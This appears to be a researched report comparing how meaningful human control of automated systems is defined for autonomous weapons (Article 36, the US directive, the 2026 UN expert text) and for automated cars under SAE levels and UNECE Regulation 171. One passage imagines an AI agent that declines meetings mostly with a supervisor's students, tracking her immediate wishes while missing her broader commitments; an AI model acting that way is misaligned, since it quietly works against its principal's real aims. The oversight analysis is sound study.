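# Meaningful human control in weapons, vehicles and workplaces: how the criteria compare and which could hold for more capable AI

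## What is meaningful human control, and what would count as having it?

Meaningful human control is enough human control over an automated system to shape what it does and to justify holding someone responsible for it. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Researchers have since applied it to automated cars, medical devices and hiring software. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can have a screen and a button and still not affect what happens. Writers on the subject broadly agree on this, but disagree about what else control requires.

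### Origins in the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The paper was a reply to the UK government, which had told Parliament that weapon systems would "always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note cast doubt on that promise. It described going from existing drones to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, with no human authorising the shot, as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be lawful provided the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions). The government's promise and the note's claims can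 both be true if "human control" means very little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and Article 36 thought that alone was clearly not enough.

Article 36 called for human control that is meaningful and applies to individual attacks. Under its criteria, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. A single attack may cover several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon moves through a series of attacks, each of which needs its own timely assessment of the target and context.

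Later the same year, in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36 applied the idea to an existing munition, the sensor-fused shell. A commander positions a search area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then look for objects that match a set of parameters, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, though lorries and school buses have engines too. The shell strikes the first match, and the commander cannot change what it hits after launch. Even so, Article 36 thought that a small, fixed area and a short time window should let a commander know what else was there and apply the law to it. On this view, much of human control consists of limits that somebody sets before the weapon acts.

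Heather Roff, a political researcher, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later reduced the idea to two premises. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) starts from the broad view that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. It adds that a human who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. The second premise is the more important one. The weapon can't fire unless the person presses the button, but she has no basis for ever declining to press it, so the computer's signal determines the outcome. For meaningful control, Roff and Moyes say, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, the user should have accurate information about the purpose, the machine and the context, humans should act in time and be able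 to intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre started from weapons that soldiers already use without controversy, and found three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. And engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

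Horowitz and Scharre left out two requirements proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics: full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting any attack. They replied that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows it only through sensors and computers. They argued that she is still in control, because she combines those readings with what she knows of the missile and the situation and judges whether to fire. A weakness of this argument is that it makes present practice the standard for what is acceptable, which Roff and Moyes listed as an open question. But it does show that a person can have control without being able to intervene up to the last moment. Direct control is intervention while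 the system operates, and indirect control is confidence that people secure beforehand through design, testing and limits on use. Much of the later debate depends on how far indirect control can substitute for direct control.

### The tracking and tracing conditions

The most influential philosophical account leans towards indirect control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. If an agoraphobic man sees good reason to run into the street and help someone but cannot do it, his mechanism fails to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted the machine as part of the mechanism and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful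 human control.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly. The car meets the condition if it makes a change that the driver finds smooth. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that fails the condition. It separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. No one could have told from its results alone that it was relying on the snow.

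The tracing condition requires that the outcome trace back to at least one human who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. For example, an airline pilot may have a collision-avoidance system that takes over in split-second emergencies. If she understands the system and knows that it is her job to check it before relying on it, a collision that results from a skipped check traces back to her. The condition fails where programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person then has both kinds of understanding. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is meant to help prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame afterwards, because a person with both kinds of understanding is able and motivated to prevent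 it.

Neither condition requires that anyone be able to step in. On this account, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave automated cars separate lanes. The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly picks an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both, because the weapon does what she has reason to want and she is plainly culpable.

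The account also leaves open whose reasons count. They may be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and they may conflict even within one person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) imagines an AI agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on her students, whom she is committed to supervising. The agent has tracked her immediate reasons and missed the broader ones. The paper also draws on *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) for the difficulty that some moral reasons may apply to anybody. A system that tracked only those could behave impeccably without its behaviour showing that any particular person is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons should be those attached to a person's role, such as supervisor.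 They accept that this limits the framework to systems that have such a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much official language instead describes human control by the person's position relative to the control loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard definitions for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

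Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal roles. A person in the loop is a gate, because the system produces no decision without them. A person on the loop is a switch, because the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. A computer that acts only if someone approves has a gate, while one that acts unless someone objects within a set time has a switch. The same person can be both. For example, a driver may have to confirm each lane change (in the loop) while the car chooses its own route unless she overrides it (on the loop). The car's emergency braking is too fast for her to correct, although she might be able to adjust the trigger distance beforehand.

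These labels describe a person's position in the process, but whether the person's presence matters depends on other things. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and always does, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may give better protection. Supervision on the loop can also be ineffective. Human Rights Watch cited an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, whose operator has about half a second to override it. The organisation therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

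### Four criteria

Four questions, adapted from the elements that Roff and Moyes listed, address what the labels miss. They apply equally to a commander, a driver or a manager. All three are "overseers" here, meaning people whose task is to supervise, approve, stop or review what the system does.

- Timing: when can a person act (before, during or after the system does), and how long do they have?
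- Understanding: what do they know about the system, the situation or the reasons for a decision?
- Veto: can they refuse, stop or reverse what the system does?
- Traceability: who answers for the outcome, and can others follow it back to that identifiable person or organisation?

A system can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The operator of the anti-rocket gun has a veto but almost no time to use it. The commander who fires a sensor-fused shell may understand the situation well, but she cannot veto the strike after launch. Traceability is easier to satisfy than the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A manufacturer can be liable for a harm that nobody in the company foresaw or understood, so somebody answers for the outcome even though no human was in a position to prevent it.

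Driving rules and labour law seldom use the phrase "meaningful human control", but they make similar demands in other words. Driving rules set out when a person must watch the road or be ready to take back the wheel. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions about workers and job applicants that are "based solely on automated processing", and its AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems used for such decisions. Baum and Laux read the data protection wording as requiring a person in the loop, which someone who approves decisions without scrutiny might formally satisfy. They read the AI Act as requiring a person with a real capacity to intervene.

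Researchers have also applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to vehicles and workplaces. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) applies tracking and tracing to drivers of partially automated cars, combining measures of what they do with reports of how much control they feel. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) apply the conditions to an imagined hiring system that scores video interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, so it has some control over the result, but much like the person at the fire button, it lacks understanding, because it receives no explanation of how the system reached any score.

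### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics have complained from early on that the phrase is too vague. Horowitz and Scharre, who wanted to keep it, warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and lead to bad policy. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Twelve years after the phrase appeared, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition.

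Part of the trouble is that people stopped specifying what humans should control. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks. By 2014, when "meaningful human control" had become a major theme of the UN weapons talks, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that speakers were leaving out "over individual attacks". They could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. Human Rights Watch (2016), for instance, wrote of control over selecting and engaging targets. The choice affects whether a weapon's use counts as being under human control. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell into a small, well-known area arguably controls the attack, but the shell's sensors make the final selection of the target.

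A deeper objection is that the phrase serves several purposes at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace it to three worries about autonomous weapons: that they will make mistakes soldiers would not, that it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide over a human life, and that no one will be responsible when things go wrong. These worries about safety, dignity and responsibility may need different remedies. A weapon that made mistakes less often than soldiers would address the worry about safety but not the one about dignity. A rule that required the manufacturer to pay for every error would hold someone responsible without requiring any human judgement in the decision. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of a gap in control, to be closed by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than of a search for someone to blame.

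Defenders of the phrase concede most of this but deny that it is a defect. Article 36 (2016) described it as a way to structure a debate, not to settle it. Roff and Moyes wrote that "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary, and that drawing the line will be a political choice. This is a fair defense of the phrase as a goal, since law also uses many words, such as "reasonable", that name a goal and are given content case by case. But an operator can't tell from a goal alone whether she has complied. For that, each field has to specify how many seconds a person gets, what they must know, what they can stop and who is accountable if they fail to stop it.

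## What must a human be able to do under military rules?

The two most detailed texts on military rules both allow weapons to choose and strike targets without a human approving each strike. One is a US Department of Defense directive, which binds the American armed forces. The other is a set of "elements" that a UN expert group adopted in September 2026 and that so far binds nobody. Both rely mostly on indirect control: people set limits before launch, and testers establish that the weapon will keep to them. Military rules give no number of seconds within which a person must be able to act, and no list of facts she must know before a weapon fires.

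### Judgment in the US directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever commanders or operators use force. The phrase is unchanged from the original directive, the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, changing the phrase would have been very significant because American diplomats had made it central to their position at the UN.

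The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying the phrase when it had the chance. The vagueness is at least convenient, because the same phrase has to cover both a homing missile and an automatic gun that defends a ship.

The United States prefers "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, if she only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Roff and Moyes used almost the same example to show that such an operator lacks meaningful control. Press reports that officers approved targets in Gaza within seconds raise the same worry. The United States concludes that rules should protect judgment, which a commander can exercise by deciding carefully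 where and when to launch a weapon that then acts alone. But the example does not show that judgment alone is enough, because a commander may judge well and have no way to make the weapon follow her judgment.

The directive deals with that problem mainly through limits on time and area. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so ten minutes over a patch of sea and two days over a province could both comply, provided that the commander intended them, the law of war allowed them and testers had shown that the weapon would stay within them.

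The directive also requires operators and commanders to understand how the weapon's autonomy works and where it fails under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and come with clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, add that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive doesn't require that operators be able to override every weapon after launch, and its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers weapons both with and without an override.

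The directive allows more than the lowest possible risk. Under its definition of "failure", minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

### Who has to approve the weapon

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, they verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they verify that trials have shown the weapon meets these requirements, and that engineers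 can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment, not people.
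- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what it means to select a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank, however precisely it is described. A missile that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew follow tactics that make it very likely only the selected targets will be in view when its sensor switches on.

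The defensive exemptions cover weapons whose operators have the least time to think. Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, are a well-known example. Operators must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive does not specify how much warning they need to do so. The department seems to have judged these weapons familiar enough, and their range of targets narrow enough, that senior officials need not examine each one. In general, the directive adjusts the amount of official scrutiny to the weapon, but specifies the amount of human control only as "appropriate".

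### The UN draft of December 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, and its members decide by consensus. In 2023 they instructed a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

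The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), declared "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary to keep autonomous weapons within the law. States should ensure it through five measures in particular:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses what the law requires.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that it undertakes by itself.
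- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, and this includes changes through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
- The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. States were to test weapons and train people so that the chain of command understood what each weapon could and could not do. They were also to take measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong.

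The draft was more specific than the American directive about what people should limit and, unlike the directive, had a rule on weapons that alter their own missions. But it was weaker on review, because it left states to review their own weapons in their own way, while the directive makes officials check each new weapon.

### What changed before adoption

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on the final day. By then, negotiators had changed several of the December clauses.

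The central phrase changed from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The reasons appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. Israel's delegate thought the old order suggested ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Pakistan's delegate objected that if only the judgment is "human", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway was also very sceptical of the change, because it saw the focus on human control as a way to keep people central to the use of force. The new order was still in place on the final day, when Turkey's delegate, according to another United Nations transcript, referred to "control and human judgment" as the wording throughout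 the text.

By the time of that debate, the limit on the number of engagements was no longer in the chair's text. Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted it restored, though Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" covered it. Norway's delegate explained that a cap requires someone to reauthorise the weapon after a certain number of strikes, which keeps the results in line with the commander's intent. Limits on hours or kilometres do not do this, since a weapon could strike many times within both. Of all the measures, the cap came closest to Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks.

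The restriction to military objects had also been removed. The ICRC wanted a stricter version that would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A house becomes a military objective only while fighters use it, and by the time a weapon strikes, they may have left and the house may again be a protected civilian object. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the session, also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly.

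The final text kept the clause on mission parameters but changed it. The September draft allowed changes to a weapon's mission parameters only if a human made or authorised them. Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate humanitarian law, because systems may lawfully update themselves within limits people have set beforehand. Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) of the final text to still allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a human has already authorised.

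*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the talks revising the text. In another reported cut, they deleted wording that required people to operate these weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. That wording was not in the December draft, so it had been added later. Its deletion still matters because Roff and Moyes had listed predictability and reliability among the conditions of meaningful control, and a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that has neither.

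Accounts from people involved support the general picture. A week later, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the report, but considered the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

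In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them. It also requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and it includes measures on accountability. Peru's delegate had earlier praised the draft for recognising that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", according to a United Nations transcript.

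The report also largely settles which weapons the elements cover. Paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that whether a system fits this description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The description still applies when planners specify a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, but planners who pick out a particular formation have chosen the targets themselves.

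EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points to a difficulty with this description. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated", while the final text covers components "operating together". In a network of sensors and launchers, the sensor that detects a target and the launcher that fires at it may change from minute to minute. The components that make up the weapon then change too, so a commander may not know in advance exactly which system she is supposed to control.

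### Does a decision before launch suffice?

The main disagreement in the final week was over whether a person must do more than determine, before launch, that an attack will be lawful. The chair had proposed that humans may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with humanitarian law.

Pakistan's delegate thought the word "provided" had large consequences, because a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act that even a careful commander may lack. Norway's delegate made the related point that Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians,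 and that circumstances can change after launch.

Ireland proposed that humans must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Israel objected even to the chair's milder wording, because it might require a human determination for each use. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through design, operational parameters and mission planning, and that the legal question is whether the attack is lawful, not how anyone decided on it.

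Norway replied to Singapore that the proposal did not demand constant control. Whenever the law requires a judgment, a person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This reading is persuasive because it requires intervention only where the law already calls for a fresh decision. Many armed forces would still find it demanding, because they could use a weapon without a communication link only on missions so short, or in places so empty, that a fresh decision would probably not be needed.

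The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but said the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC regarded the listed measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary, and noted that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options. Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helps explain how states that disagreed so much could adopt the same report.

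Governments described the result quite differently. On the final day, before the group adopted the report, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. Turkey therefore reads each "must" in the text as restating an obligation that states already have. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law but held that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. On that view, outsiders have little to check, because any form of control a state chooses will count. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, and argued that differing national interpretations would undermine the law unless states negotiated a protocol.

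### The Review Conference

Austria hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 would open those negotiations. But countries pledged only further discussions to develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The pledge left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

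### Proposals from scholars

Scholars have tried to define meaningful human control more exactly than the diplomats have. In 2022 the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik divided it into five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering means matching a weapon and its settings to a target. Context control means shaping the circumstances in which the weapon will operate, for example by restricting where and for how long. A commander who knows the weapon and the situation, chooses suitable settings and restricts the context should be able to predict what will happen, and can fairly be held accountable for it. Most of this work comes before launch, as it does in the American directive. Kwik's division is useful because it shows how the elements depend on one another. For example, a two-hour limit helps only if someone knows what is likely to happen in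 the area during that time.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) began by giving human control three roles. It should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not turn into an attack on civilians. It should make it possible to hold someone accountable. And it should ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Good training and design improve the quality of human involvement, but Amoroso and Tamburrini considered it more important to settle which powers belong only to human operators.

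Amoroso and Tamburrini used a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a human finds and selects the targets. At the second, a human chooses from targets that a computer suggests. At the third, the computer selects the targets and a human approves or rejects them. At the fourth, a human can only override an attack that the computer has begun. At the lowest, a human defines the mission and the weapon does the rest. They wanted the more demanding levels to be the default, with agreed exceptions for cases such as defence against incoming munitions.

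Their scheme improves on the word "appropriate" because an outsider can tell which level a weapon has reached, but the levels describe only what a person may do, not how well she does it. An operator who approves every selection by reflex is at the middle level yet fulfils none of the three roles. The fail-safe role also needs a person with time to act, while a commander might fulfil the moral role by deliberating for a day and then launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

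### A munition that hunts radars

An example shows what the American directive and the UN text demand in practice. A commander wants to fly aircraft through a valley covered by enemy air-defence radars. She doesn't know where the radars are, because their crews move them and switch them on only briefly. So she launches a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, which circles until it detects a target and then dives on it. Planners have given it an area 20 kilometres across, a two-hour window and a list of radar signals. It will attack the first source in that area whose signal matches the list.

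Under the directive, this munition is an autonomous weapon system because the list describes a class of targets, not a specific group. Because it is used to attack rather than defend, it needs senior approval before development and again before it enters service, unless officials have already approved the type or waived the review. If scouts had located one radar battery, and the commander had launched the munition so that its sensor would very probably detect only that battery, the same hardware could have counted as semi-autonomous and avoided the review. The UN description also covers the munition in the valley, since it selects which radar to attack and can kill the crew.

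Both texts put the main decision before launch. The directive then requires the munition to stay within the area and the two hours that the commander intended. If no radar switches on before the window closes, the munition must end the engagement or get input from an operator. The dropped UN limit on the number of engagements would make no difference here, because the munition has one warhead. But if the commander launched 40 munitions under one command, with a cap of five strikes, someone would have to make a new decision while 35 were still in the air.

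To satisfy the criterion of understanding, the commander must know what the sensor recognises and what might confuse it, but she need not know which radar the munition will hit. Testers should have found out whether a civilian airport's radar resembles anything on the target list. She also needs recent intelligence about the valley to know whether the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital, and that intelligence gets older while the munition circles. The ICRC's proposed limit would help prevent another kind of mistake by requiring planners to leave an airport radar that the army has borrowed off the list. Such a radar is a military objective only through its use, whereas an air-defence radar is one by nature.

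The rival readings of the UN text matter most for the veto. Suppose that seventy minutes after launch, families fleeing the fighting stop for the night next to a radar that is switched off. The commander can call the munition back if it has a data link. Otherwise, she can only hope that the radar stays off. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivation but does not specify that they must work after launch, except in weapons designed for operator supervision. The December UN draft would have allowed a munition that destroys itself when its window closes. On Israel's reading, carefully choosing the area, window and signals could be all the control that the law requires. On Norway's reading, the families' arrival calls for a new judgment that the commander must be able to act on, so she needs either a data link or a much shorter window.

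The munition might also detect an unlisted signal, conclude that it comes from a new model of radar and add it to the list. Under the September draft, a human would have to authorise that change. Turkey's reading would still let the munition choose its own route and dodge missiles. The directive restricts changes to the target list in a similar but less direct way, because an attack on an unlisted source would fall outside what the commander intended.

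If the munition kills the families, investigators can identify the people involved. Under the directive, those who authorised and operated it had to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and senior officials approved the design. The UN draft likewise called for a responsible chain of command and for states to investigate possible violations. Under the law of command responsibility, the commander's criminal liability depends largely on what she knew or should have known. But she may have relied on sound tests and on intelligence that was accurate at launch, and the officials may have approved a weapon that worked as its designers promised. Investigators could then trace the deaths to several people and find that each had taken reasonable care.

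## What must a human be able to do under driving rules?

Driving rules are much more exact than military rules about what a person must do. They set how many seconds a driver may look away, how much force she may need to turn the wheel against the system, and how long a car must wait for her before it stops by itself. But if a car can finish its journey or stop safely without help, the rules don't require anyone inside to drive, and they require almost nothing else of the passengers. They depend instead on officials who approve the design, engineers who test it and limits on where the car may go.

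### The SAE levels

Regulators commonly describe automated cars using the six levels of J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Each level divides the work of driving between a person and a system. That work covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination.

| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over on failure | Where the system works |
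|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (the system handles either steering or speed) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System, with the driver supervising | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
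| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The "limited conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed to work. A manufacturer sets this domain for every car of a model, often years before any particular journey. A commander who confines a munition to one valley for two hours sets a similar limit, but only for a single attack.

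A level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well the system does it. A level 4 car that keeps hitting kerbs is still level 4, and a good level 2 car with an alert driver may be safer. One car can also offer different levels on the same journey, such as level 3 on a motorway and level 2 on the road leading to it. The driver has to know which level is active, because her duties change even though the car steers in much the same way.

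The biggest change in those duties comes between levels 2 and 3. According to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), only systems at level 3 and above may let the driver disengage from driving. Only these systems can handle every situation reasonably expected within their domain without further input from the driver.

### Level 2: watching throughout

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and covers level 2 systems, which both steer and control speed. The driver remains responsible for the car at all times. She must keep watch because the system may pass one of its own limits without detecting it. Manufacturers have to list the limits that their system cannot detect and convince the approval authority that the car is safe regardless. The regulation also allows for the possibility that a system might not follow every country's traffic rules,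 and relies on the driver's involvement to compensate.

The car must in turn check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where she is looking. Under the original text of the regulation, if she looks down at her phone while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, the car must warn her within 5 seconds to look up. Within 3 more seconds it must intensify the warning with a sound or vibration, and within another 5 it must signal her to take back control immediately. If she still does nothing, it must begin bringing itself to a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the intensified warning, which is at most 18 seconds after she looked away.

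The warning sequence for hands is slower. The first request comes within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. A stronger request follows within 10 seconds, and the car must begin stopping within 10 seconds of that. These are upper limits, so a manufacturer can have the car warn earlier or skip a stage. If the car begins such a stop more than once on a journey, the system must stay unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

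The regulation addresses some ways drivers could cheat. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road. A glance back at the road must last at least a fifth of a second to count, and manufacturers must deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. But UNECE concedes that current systems cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", so a driver who stares ahead while thinking about a meeting passes every check. UNECE also warns in the regulation that a better system is likely to make the problem worse, because drivers trust it more and supervise it less.

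A level 2 driver has a very strong veto. She can switch the system off at any time or override it by steering, by accelerating or by braking harder than it does. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, about the force it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The manufacturer must also keep the car's movements mild enough for her to correct, allowing for her reaction time.

The rules on understanding are weaker. Manufacturers must explain in plain language, free of charge, what the system can and cannot do, and must not mislead customers about its level of automation. But UNECE admits that neither the regulation nor the authorities can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material. The American weapons directive requires operators to be trained, but someone can buy a level 2 car and drive it home the same day without any training on the system.

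Newer rules give the driver less to do. The original UNECE regulation had detailed rules only for manoeuvres that the driver commands or confirms. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed amendments that let the car begin a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, without the driver's confirmation. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the road safety campaign group ETSC (European Transport Safety Council), drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on other roads. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver changes from a gate, who has to command or confirm each lane change, to a switch, who has to notice a bad lane change and stop it.

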